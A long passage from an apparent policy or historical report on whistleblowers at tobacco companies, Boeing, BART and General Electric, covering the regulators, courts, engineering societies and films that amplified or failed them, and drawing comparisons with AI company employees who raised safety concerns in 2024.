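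The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed on 22 June 2009, gave the FDA the authority over tobacco that the Supreme Court had said it lacked. Henry Waxman sponsored the Act in the House. It required the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rule, banned most flavoured cigarettes, though not menthol, and required companies to give the FDA lists of ingredients and documents on health effects. The FDA may lower nicotine levels but may not reduce them to zero or ban cigarettes. It did not propose a general limit on nicotine in cigarettes until January 2025.

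Insiders had less influence on the Act than on the earlier investigation. By 2009 the main facts were no longer in doubt, because Philip Morris had publicly accepted in 1999 that smoking was addictive. The company had also supported limited FDA regulation since at least 2001. Its competitors complained that advertising restrictions would protect Marlboro's market lead. George W. Bush's administration had opposed the bill, so the change of president also mattered.

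### What each kind of body can do

The tobacco insiders needed someone to protect them from their employers' contracts, obtain evidence they did not have, and order the companies to change. Few public bodies can do all three well.

| Body | Protecting a speaker from contract claims | Compelling documents and sworn answers | Ordering a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing | Usually, especially for a witness under subpoena | Yes, if the chairman or a majority supports it | No, because Congress must first pass a law |
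| Accident commission | Partly, because witnesses speak at official request | Sworn answers, but subpoenas only if the law provides for them | No, it can only recommend |
| Regulator | Often, by keeping names secret | Depends on the powers Congress has given it | Yes, within those powers |
| Civil court | Yes, though a judge can also enforce silence | Yes, on matters relevant to the case | Yes, for the violation proved |

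Protection from contract claims is also limited. A Kentucky judge tried to silence Wigand, and none of these bodies could stop Brown & Williamson from compiling its dossier on him.

An accident commission has little formal power, and its influence depends on the officials who receive its report. The Rogers Commission could only recommend changes to the shuttle, but NASA could not easily resume flights without making them. Congress had to pass a resolution in 1979 to give the Three Mile Island commission subpoena power.

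Congress, the FDA and the states suing tobacco companies worked best when they shared evidence. DeNoble's study went from the FDA to Waxman's subcommittee, Williams's papers went from a Mississippi lawyer to Congress and then to the FDA, and FDA findings helped the states' lawsuits. An insider who reached one of these bodies could therefore influence the others without approaching them separately.

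### Acting before people are hurt

The main objection to using tobacco as a model is that policy changed so slowly. Waxman told the 1994 hearing that smoking killed nearly half a million Americans a year. At 400,000 a year, about six million died between that hearing and the 2009 Act. Nobody knows how many of those deaths earlier rules could have prevented, since many of the people who died had already smoked for decades. The state lawsuits also required harm to happen first, because Mississippi could not have claimed its medical costs until people became ill.

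The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying their own products. DeNoble testified that Philip Morris told him it was closing his laboratory because his work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

Congress and regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Congress examined the General Electric engineers' charges three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the FDA requires drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should likewise use modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) as evidence about AI before harm occurs.

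But Congress has often given regulators such powers only after a disaster. In 1938 it passed the food and drug law that Kessler later relied on, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In the nuclear case, legal power was not enough. The NRC could already order changes to reactors or shut them down in 1976, but its staff did not agree with the engineers that the dangers justified doing either.

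## The Boeing whistleblowers and the 737 MAX

The Boeing employees who warned about the 737 MAX had advantages that most earlier insiders lacked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and oversees their manufacture, could ground an airliner or limit its production. A federal law already protected aviation workers who reported safety violations. After two crashes, Congress and the press were eager to hear from them. These conditions helped later witnesses be heard and let officials check many of their claims, but they did not reliably protect the witnesses' careers, and most of the action against Boeing followed accidents rather than testimony.

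### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

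The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened when that sensor failed. On 28 October 2018 MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air jet bound for Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after a different crew had counteracted MCAS more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

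Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course, without time in a simulator. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026) reports that Boeing did not tell key FAA staff about changes to MCAS before they set the training requirements. The Justice Department later accused the company of deceiving the FAA group responsible for that decision. The House committee also found that Boeing had kept from the FAA, airlines and pilots a 2012 test result in which its own test pilot found that responding too slowly to MCAS could be "catastrophic". Boeing believed the regulations did not require it to share that result.

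This fact was concealed, but the best-known evidence of it came from company messages. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators about the software. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson was a retired Navy captain and a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, more than four months before the first crash, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished planes stood outside waiting for parts. Pierson wrote that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures, and that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He recommended pausing the production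 line.

Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but it took more than five weeks to arrange a meeting. Pierson later testified that when he told Campbell the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Campbell said he was already acting on the concerns. Production continued to rise, and Pierson retired early that August.

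In December 2019, Edward Pierson described the "alarming state" of the factory to the House committee (*Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, 2019) and suggested a connection with the crashes. He complained that nobody had asked why "two brand-new AOA sensors on two brand-new planes" had failed, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Testifies On Unsafe Conditions At Boeing 737 Factory*. HeraldNet's *Former Boeing manager in Renton warned about 737 Max problems* reported that Boeing called the suggested link "completely unfounded" and said no investigating authority had blamed conditions at the factory.

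The evidence for Pierson's link is weak in the Lion Air case. The day before the accident, a mechanic replaced the original sensor with a used one that a Florida repair company had rebuilt. The sensor that triggered MCAS on the fatal flight therefore did not come from the Renton production line, although the original had also given trouble. In 2022 Ethiopia's investigators blamed the Ethiopian crash on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

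Pierson could still have been right that the factory was unsafe. FlightGlobal reported that lawmakers pressed the FAA's head to review his allegations, and the agency said it was looking into conditions at the factory. But a badly run factory does not explain why Boeing let a single sensor control MCAS.

### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected safety system

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who specialised in cockpit systems, worked on the design of the MAX. In 2014 he pressed Boeing to add *synthetic airspeed*, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements if its usual instruments fail. The calculation uses the angle of attack, so it can also help reveal a faulty sensor. Boeing's larger 787 already had such a system.

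Ewbank left in 2015 in protest at the design and returned in 2018 to work on another aircraft. He filed an internal ethics complaint only after the second crash. In it, he alleged that managers had twice rejected the system because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training, and that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, then rejected it a third time. HeraldNet reported that three former colleagues supported his account. Boeing passed the complaint to the Justice Department, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019).

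Company records supported much of what he said. In a 2013 email, a technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardise the plan to avoid simulator training. A Boeing document of March 2014 nevertheless recommended adding it to the 737. Boeing declined to discuss the complaint. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, told House staff that he had not known of the proposal, but managers sometimes rejected changes because of cost or schedule, or because the aircraft did not need them.

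Nobody has established that the system would have prevented the crashes. Ewbank himself was not sure, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*, and a former senior employee thought he overestimated its value on an aircraft with fewer sensors than the 787. The House committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue, but the Ethiopian pilots had correctly diagnosed the problem without it.

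In June 2020 Ewbank wrote to a Senate committee that fixing MCAS alone would not make the MAX safe. Gates reported in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* that the FBI had interviewed Ewbank and that Boeing had placed him on leave after his complaint became public, although the company called him an employee "in good standing". The FAA let the MAX fly again that November without synthetic airspeed.

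Ewbank's idea later succeeded in part. In December 2022 Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX from a modern standard for cockpit alerts, on condition that Boeing equip them and older MAX aircraft with a system to cross-check angle-of-attack readings. European regulators had also pressed for such a change, so Ewbank deserves only some of the credit.

### Barnett, Dean and Salehpour

The next three witnesses worked on different aircraft or for different employers, and none of them claimed to have discovered the fault in MCAS.

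**John Barnett** was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until 2017. He said workers had left sharp metal shavings near wiring, lost track of defective parts and fitted some of them to aircraft. He also said a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he tested had failed. Boeing denied compromising safety. In 2017 the FAA found that the factory could not account for at least 53 defective parts, and required Boeing to clear shavings from new aircraft before delivery. The agency did not substantiate his claim about oxygen, because Boeing said it had already identified faulty bottles and was dealing with them.

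Barnett also accused Boeing of retaliation in a complaint he filed in January 2017. He was still waiting for a trial when he died in Charleston in March 2024, during a week when lawyers were questioning him for the case. The county coroner and the city's police concluded that he died by suicide.

**Joshua Dean** was a quality inspector at Spirit AeroSystems, the Kansas company that built fuselages for the MAX. In October 2022 he told managers about wrongly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, the dome that seals the rear of the cabin. Spirit dismissed him in April 2023 after he missed a different defect, and he said the company had made him a scapegoat. Boeing and Spirit disclosed the drilling problem that August. Boeing said the problem posed no immediate danger to aircraft in service, and the FAA agreed. The FAA later told Dean that an approved safety programme had dealt with his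 allegations, but would not disclose details. He died in hospital in April 2024 after a severe infection, and no official finding has attributed his death to anything but illness.

**Sam Salehpour**, a Boeing quality engineer, said workers used too much force to join sections of the 787's fuselage and left gaps larger than the limit of five thousandths of an inch. He feared that the strain would weaken the aircraft over decades. Boeing called his claims inaccurate and said that a test simulating 165,000 flights had produced no fatigue in the structure. Boeing had already stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022 while it dealt with the gaps, but Salehpour and the company disagreed about whether Boeing had solved the problem and how dangerous the remaining gaps were. The FAA was investigating his claims when he testified in April 2024.

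The official findings therefore confirmed some of the defects these men described, but not all the dangers they feared. An inspector could check Barnett's and Dean's reports of lost parts and misdrilled holes within months, while Salehpour's forecast could take decades to test.

### The door plug and the Senate hearings

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet over Oregon. CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back.

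The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) attributed the blowout to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" failures in how it handled parts removal. These findings support Pierson's 2018 warning that employees were bypassing procedures, but they do not show that the same conditions persisted at Renton for five and a half years, because the pandemic and a long production halt changed the workforce during that time.

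Two Senate committees held hearings on Boeing on 17 April 2024. One heard from an expert panel that Congress had created to review the company's safety culture. The other, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, heard from Salehpour and Pierson, along with a former FAA engineer and an aviation safety specialist. Salehpour said his managers had threatened him and moved him to another programme after he raised concerns. Boeing said it prohibited retaliation.

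Pierson told the senators that records of the door plug work existed, that he had given them to the FBI and that Boeing was concealing them. Boeing had said it could find no record of the plug's removal, and the safety board later concluded that workers had never created the required record. Pierson may have had other papers about the same repair, but the finding weakened his charge of concealment. It did not excuse Boeing, because the missing record was one reason nobody noticed the missing bolts.

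### Separating accidents from testimony

The FAA's limit on production is the easiest measure to explain. On 24 January 2024, 19 days after the door plug failed, the agency barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. The Senate hearings came 12 weeks later, so they could not have caused the limit. Pierson had asked for a production pause in 2018 and repeated his concerns to Congress in 2019, but neither warning led the FAA to limit production.

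Witnesses may have had more influence on the certification law of December 2020. The law required manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems. It also tightened control over Boeing employees who approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The House committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash and collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the accounts of Pierson and other whistleblowers critical to the investigation.

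The records might have supported much of the law without the whistleblowers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees acting for the FAA said they had experienced "undue influence". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called its final report "partisan", but that objection does not apply to Boeing's own survey. Ewbank's letter is also unlikely to have prompted the Senate's proposal to tighten the FAA's delegation of work, because a leading senator's office learned of the letter only just before the hearing held that same week. The crashes best explain why Congress acted, though insiders may have helped it decide what to change.

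The criminal case began with MCAS. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. According to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*, this included $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty.

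The door plug failed two days before the three-year agreement ended. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, links the accident to that decision in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). Although he is not neutral, the timing supports him. Insiders may have given prosecutors useful evidence about Boeing's conduct, but without the accident the charge would probably have lapsed.

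Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing agreed instead to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million to improve compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor approved the dismissal that November because he believed he had no power to prevent it, though he thought the deal failed to "secure the necessary accountability" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported in May that the court would not reconsider.

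### Boeing's position by 2026

The scandals led to a 20-month grounding of Boeing's best-selling aircraft and contributed to the departure of two chief executives, but they did not destroy its business. The company delivered 600 airliners in 2025, its highest total since 2018. That autumn the FAA raised the production limit to 42 MAX aircraft a month and again let Boeing issue some of its own airworthiness certificates. The agency had also proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations, some connected with the door plug. One analyst estimated before the grounding that Boeing could make several times that amount on a single MAX.

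In 2026 Boeing won the dismissal of a shareholder suit over the door plug, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*, but it still faced claims from bereaved families, including a third damages trial over the Ethiopian crash.

Legal protection for witnesses was also limited. AIR21, a federal law passed in 2000, lets aviation workers seek reinstatement and lost pay if an employer punishes them for reporting a violation. The 2020 law explicitly extended it to aircraft manufacturers. It provides a remedy after retaliation, but Barnett had waited seven years for one. Inman and Kosak (2022), in *Air travel could be much safer with an aviation whistleblower program*, argued that the FAA also needed a whistleblower office, anonymous reporting and rewards like those available in the car industry. Inman's law firm had represented Pierson and stood to gain clients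 from such a scheme, but that is no reason to doubt that delay discourages complaints.

### The AI departures of the same spring

While Salehpour was testifying about fuselage gaps, several safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, and in June 2024 current and former AI employees published the Right to Warn letter. The Boeing witnesses mostly described particular parts, records and procedures, while the AI employees mostly described their companies' priorities and the dangers they expected.

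When Barnett reported missing parts, FAA inspectors could go to the factory and count the parts. They could also compare the holes Dean reported with an approved drawing and order repairs if the discrepancy was dangerous. In 2024, no American agency had similar authority over AI models or an approved design to compare them with.

But this contrast is overstated. Ewbank's main complaint was also about priorities. No regulation required synthetic airspeed, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the original MAX had complied with the rules. Ewbank was forecasting when he said another disaster was "just a matter of time", as was Salehpour when he said he feared metal fatigue and failure. Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4 concerned a specific product and procedure, and reporters could read the restrictive terms in OpenAI's exit agreements.

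The witnesses also differed in whether they spoke before or after an accident. By April 2024 Boeing had suffered two fatal crashes and a blowout, so senators already had reason to take Salehpour seriously. Nader wrote in Scientific American that the press referred positively to "Boeing whistle-blowers", but he was describing coverage after the crashes. The AI employees had no comparable disaster to point to. Their position was closer to Pierson's in June 2018. He had a detailed account of the factory and a manager willing to answer his email, but there had been no accident to make anyone stop the line.

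## Engineering societies and ethics codes as support for dissenters

An engineer whose managers ignore a warning can also turn to a professional society. American engineering societies have long required their members to put public safety first, but they have rarely protected anyone who lost a job for doing so. Their investigations could make a dissenter more credible, but their awards usually came after the dissenter's career had been damaged.

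### What the codes require

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted its first code of ethics in 1914. It covered dealings with clients and other engineers but not any duty to the public (ASCE 2007). In 1946 several societies agreed on canons that included "due regard for the safety of life and health of the public", according to PDHengineer, a training company. An engineer could satisfy that wording by weighing safety against a client's interests. By 1973 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had made the duty to public welfare "paramount" in its code, and ASCE adopted similar wording in 1976.

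ASCE (2011) traces its stricter code partly to scandals, above all the resignation of Vice-President Spiro Agnew during an investigation into kickbacks on an engineering contract. The society therefore had to repair its own reputation as well as protect the public. ASCE (2014) explained that, under the version of the code then in force, an engineer's loyalty to a client could never conflict with the duty to the public.

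NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* also says that engineers whose judgment is overruled when life or property is in danger must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". It forbids them to reveal an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code itself allows it. An engineer has to decide alone whether the danger is serious enough and which authority is appropriate. The philosopher Michael Davis observed that many questions in the field depend on what "public", "safety" and "paramount" mean (Davis 1998, in *Engineering and ethics*).

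These duties fall on the engineer. The employer has not promised to follow the code and, unless a law or contract prevents it, can overrule the engineer and then dismiss him. A society can expel a member who breaks the code, but it has no power over a company that pressed the member to do so.

### The BART engineers

Three engineers tested these duties at the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco whose trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University who campaigned for the three men, reconstructed the case from more than 40 documents. He could not interview any of the engineers before he published his account in 1973.

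Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, began sending his superiors memos about the train control system in 1969. In one he predicted that once the railway was fully open, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought BART and its contractors were supervising the installation and testing badly. In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors.

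Helix gave the story to the press, and in February 1972 the board voted by about ten to two to support the managers. The managers then identified the three men who had gone to Helix and dismissed them in early March without giving written reasons.

On 2 October, three weeks after the first passengers boarded, a train ran past the end of the station at Fremont and injured several people. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* explains that an electrical fault corrupted a speed command, so the train sped up when it should have slowed down. The engineers had not predicted this accident, and Hjortsvang's figure was for failures that would stop trains. But a panel of three senior engineers appointed for the state senate, along with several other investigations, confirmed the engineers' general complaint that the control system was poorly designed.

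The local chapter of the California Society of Professional Engineers helped bring about those investigations. Bruder had telephoned the society's president the day before the board meeting. Two chapter members reviewed the case and agreed with the main points, and the society sent a report to the state senate. The report made the three engineers' warning more credible and brought it to people with more power than they had. The legislature acknowledged the report as the starting point of its own investigation.

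The society did much less for the men themselves. It considered going to court on their behalf but never did. In November 1972 some of its officers, including the president who had first taken up the case, accused the chapter of unethical behaviour under a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But by the end of the year the society had dropped the case, apparently because some members worked for the firms building BART.

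### The IEEE's brief

The three men sued BART for $885,000. Unger and a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), to which they belonged, urged the institute to intervene. On 9 January 1975 it filed an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from an organisation that is not a party to the case. The brief took no position on the facts. Its argument ran as follows:

1. An engineer has a professional obligation to protect the public.
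2. An engineer's contract of employment therefore contains an implied term that he will do so.
3. An employer who dismisses an engineer for protecting the public breaks that term.

Conclusion: the court should treat such a dismissal as a breach of contract.

If the court had agreed, a code that bound only engineers would have limited what their employers could do. The court never ruled, because BART offered a settlement soon after the filing, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers accepted.

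IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, written by a volunteer who wants the institute to help dissenters again, credits the brief with producing the settlement. The timing is consistent with this, but the men received less than a tenth of what they had claimed. They were short of money, and their case was weakened because they had lied to their managers by denying that they were behind Helix's intervention. The lie was understandable in people who feared dismissal, but it gave BART a reason to fire them that was unrelated to safety.

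### How the IEEE built its ethics support and closed it

In March 1974 the same IEEE committee had unanimously asked the institute to set up permanent support for engineers in this position. Its suggested methods included mediation, published investigations, lawsuits and public condemnation of employers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. Some directors wanted only a procedure for disciplining members. In 1978 the institute created a Member Conduct Committee to handle both discipline and support.

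The committee soon recommended supporting Virginia Edgerton, whose employer had dismissed her after she warned that a planned computer system might slow New York's police dispatching. It then did almost nothing for 18 years. In *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999), Unger blamed a lack of publicity, since most members did not know the support existed.

In August 1996 an ethics committee that Unger later chaired opened a hotline. One or two people a week contacted it, mostly by email. One engineer reported that his managers had told him to falsify tests on computer chips. Another had found that a misplaced valve in a breathing device could expose infants to dangerous pressure. The volunteers gave no legal advice. They told some engineers who had been badly treated that they would do better to find another job. The volunteers referred two cases to the conduct committee, and the institute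 agreed to support both.

The institute's executive committee closed the hotline a year later, after its lawyers and insurance committee warned that someone might sue. Unger replied that nobody had sued over the hotline or threatened to. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, with about as many members, answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never faced a lawsuit over them. Insurers offered $1 million of cover for about $5,000 a year. A task force appointed by the executive committee recommended reopening the hotline, but the committee refused.

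Unger was defending his own project, and one quiet year is a short test. An accountant asking how a rule applies is also less likely to provoke a lawsuit than an engineer accusing an employer of fraud. But a society mainly worried about liability would probably have discussed the insurance offer in more detail. The executive committee's treasurer called the policies unsatisfactory without explaining why.

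Members had also hoped to set up a fund for dismissed engineers with voluntary contributions. The institute's lawyer thought the fund might endanger the institute's tax-exempt status and advised asking the tax authorities first. The ethics committee agreed to ask, but the lawyer then accepted a new objection, that the request might lead the authorities to examine the institute's other activities, and the fund never opened.

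In 2005 the IEEE board added a rule that the conduct committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". Walter Elden, a former member of the committee, reports in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* (2015) that a staff manager confirmed the rule covered disputes about ethics as well as union matters. He also points out that in the three main cases the IEEE had supported, the engineers had already lost their jobs. Even at its most active, the IEEE helped engineers after retaliation and did little to prevent it.

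### Honours for some and silence for others

In 1978 the institute's committee on the social implications of technology gave its first award for public service to the BART engineers, who each received a certificate and $750. It later gave the award to Edgerton, to Rick Parks for his stand over the cleanup at Three Mile Island, and in 2001 to Salvador Castro, who had found the fault in the infants' breathing device. The award showed colleagues and future employers that other engineers respected what the winners had done, but it could not replace a salary.

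Minor wrote his resignation letter partly to persuade other nuclear engineers, but no engineering society is known to have defended or condemned the three General Electric men. They had resigned, so there was no dismissal for a society to fight, though one could have appointed reviewers to examine their claims, as the Californian chapter did in the BART case.

Boisjoly received much more recognition, all of it after the *Challenger* disaster had proved him right. The American Association for the Advancement of Science honoured him in 1988, and UMass Lowell lists an award from the National Space Society and a certificate of appreciation from NASA. In *Engineering Ethics*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he urged students to make their societies support members instead of "supporting the industry agenda". He thought that technical societies depended too heavily on industry's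 resources, although he saw signs of improvement at NSPE.

The tobacco insiders were scientists, so the engineering codes did not cover them. Wigand relied on his lawyers, a private investigator and CBS. The American Medical Association's journal published the research on Brown & Williamson's documents, which gave the documents authority but did not protect Wigand from the company.

### Why licensing gave little leverage

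A licence can strengthen an engineer's position where the law requires one. If a state requires a licensed engineer to approve a bridge's plans, an engineer who refuses to sign can delay the project until the owner finds another willing to risk their own licence. Thiokol's engineers had no such power. When McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*, Kilminster signed it.

Most American engineers work without a licence. In 1978 about 30 per cent of the country's million or so practising engineers had one. State laws commonly exempt people who design products for a manufacturer (the "industrial exemption"), and many also exempt employees of public utilities. NSPE explains that these laws generally do not bind the federal government either, so they do not cover most of NASA's engineers.

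The societies disagree about whether to end the industrial exemption. NSPE (2014) wants states to phase it out for anyone in charge of engineering work that could affect public safety. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the exemption and argued that removing it would burden engineers and companies without making the public safer. It offered to reconsider if states made it much easier to use one state's licence in another. Machine Design's *Getting Rid of Engineering Licensing-Exemption Law* (2022) calls it hypocritical for engineers to declare public safety paramount while accepting laws that let unlicensed people run dangerous projects.

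Boisjoly had no licence in 1986 and later passed the examinations for one. He told students that with a licence he might have "threatened them with my code of ethics" on the night before the launch. But he also recalled that his boss, a registered professional engineer, had said nothing in the meetings before the launch or to the presidential commission. A licence gives engineers something to lose by approving unsafe work, but it has much less effect on those whose signature isn't required.

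Licensing boards also exist to discipline engineers, but they usually act after the harm is done, and none could have given Boisjoly his job back. He praised Missouri's board for revoking the licences of the engineers responsible for the walkways that collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people.

### What AI staff have

No American state requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The states' licensing exam for software engineers ended in 2019 because so few people took it.

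The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. Under that code, members should report signs that a system might cause harm, and they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. It also includes a caution that misguided reports can do harm. ACM can expel members who break the code, but AI companies do not require their staff to belong, and no body can bar an AI researcher from practising. Help from computing societies can also be narrow. For example, the IEEE Computer Society runs a service for reporting misconduct such as harassment and discrimination at its conferences.

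Newer groups now do some of the work that the IEEE abandoned. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets AI employees discuss a concern securely and anonymously. AIWI also connects them with lawyers who work for free and lists organisations that give grants for legal costs. These services provide most of what Unger wanted from the hotline and the fund, and they are available before a dismissal.

Co-workers have helped too. In all six of AIWI's named cases, the insider received some public support through press coverage, open letters, social media or collective action by employees. Shane Jones, who warned in 2024 that Microsoft's image generator produced violent pictures, still worked for Microsoft when AIWI last updated his case. But AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so a sceptical official will give its backing less weight than a finding by independent experts who could have ruled against the insider.

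### Whether a profession would help

The case for making AI development a profession rests on what the ethics codes did achieve. An employee who cites a duty that all her colleagues share is harder to dismiss as a malcontent. Courts might eventually read that duty into her contract, as the IEEE proposed. In Scientific American, Nader listed independence among the principles of any profession and named AI among the unregulated fields where he saw engineers losing it.

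Experts who disagree about a danger cannot all have a duty to report it. New Jersey's supreme court faced this problem in 1980, in a case that Unger saw as taking the BART argument further. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a medicine on people because it contained a large amount of saccharin. She resigned after the company took her off the project, and then sued. The court accepted that a professional code could sometimes make a dismissal unlawful, but it ruled against her because her colleagues held a different medical opinion and her profession's code did not clearly forbid the research.

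AI researchers disagree far more widely than Pierce and her colleagues did. One may believe that public safety requires a company to stop training larger models, while another believes that stopping would expose the public to a less careful competitor. Both could sincerely claim to hold safety paramount. NSPE's rule would require each to notify an authority whenever managers overruled them, and the authority would receive opposite warnings.

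A narrower duty would avoid much of this trouble. A code could require AI staff to report a test result that their company had withheld from a regulator, or a release that broke the company's published safety policy. People who disagree about the ultimate danger can agree on whether those things happened. Such a duty would do little for someone like Coxon, who warned about where the whole technology is heading. A society could appoint a panel to examine the arguments for that kind of warning, but its members would need the companies' permission to see unreleased models.

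A profession can also turn its rules against the people they are supposed to protect. The BART chapter had to defend itself against a rule meant to stop engineers from criticising one another. NSPE once told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety (NSPE, 2026), but in 1978 the Court struck the ban down as an illegal restraint on competition. A society of AI developers would probably draw many of its leading members from a handful of companies, and those members would help decide which warnings counted as unprofessional.

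## Films about engineer and tobacco whistleblowers

Films brought the insiders' stories to far more people than engineering societies could. *The China Syndrome* (1979) presented the concerns of the three General Electric engineers to millions of viewers but barely credited the engineers. *The Insider* (1999) made Jeffrey Wigand famous, but only after the tobacco companies had settled with the states. A study of *The Insider* found small effects on its audience. The effect of *The China Syndrome* is much harder to estimate because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down 12 days after the film opened.

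### What the engineers gave to The China Syndrome

After leaving General Electric, Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, which advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*. In the thriller, a television reporter (Jane Fonda) and her cameraman (Michael Douglas) witness a near-accident at a nuclear plant outside Los Angeles. *N-Plant Gone Haywire* (Gillette, 1979) reports that the screen credits gave only the firm's name.

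The documentary film-maker Mike Gray, not the engineers, started *The China Syndrome*. Deese (2020) recounts in *Reel Impact* that Gray got the idea from Henry Kendall, a physicist who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists. Government scientists had used the term "China syndrome" for an imagined accident in which molten fuel burns through the floor of a reactor building, as if heading for China. Gray was on his third draft when Michael Douglas agreed to produce the film.

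Much of the plot came from real incidents. A stuck recorder pen had misled operators at the Dresden plant near Chicago in 1970, and the fictional reactor's water shortage came from the Browns Ferry fire. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had records of such incidents, so Gray could have found them without the engineers. It is unclear which details came from the engineers, but their advice probably made the film more convincing, since much of the action takes place in a control room and Minor had managed work on reactor controls and instruments.

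The film's hero has simpler evidence than the engineers had. Most of their charges in 1976 concerned risks that the regulator already knew about and had judged acceptable. Jack Lemmon plays a control-room supervisor who discovers that a contractor has submitted copies of one X-ray as proof that many welds are sound. Viewers can recognise this as fraud without understanding reactors. Gillette found a real precedent in Massachusetts. Boston Edison paid a $12,000 fine there in 1975 because a contractor's employee had falsified weld inspections, though investigators found no weakness in those welds.

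### The industry's criticism

General Electric withdrew its sponsorship of a Barbara Walters television special because Fonda discussed the film on it. GE said the film could "cause undue public concern", but Douglas pointed out that the company had not seen it (Hilder, *'China Syndrome'*, published the day before the film's release). A nuclear trade association sent film reviewers large amounts of pro-nuclear material.

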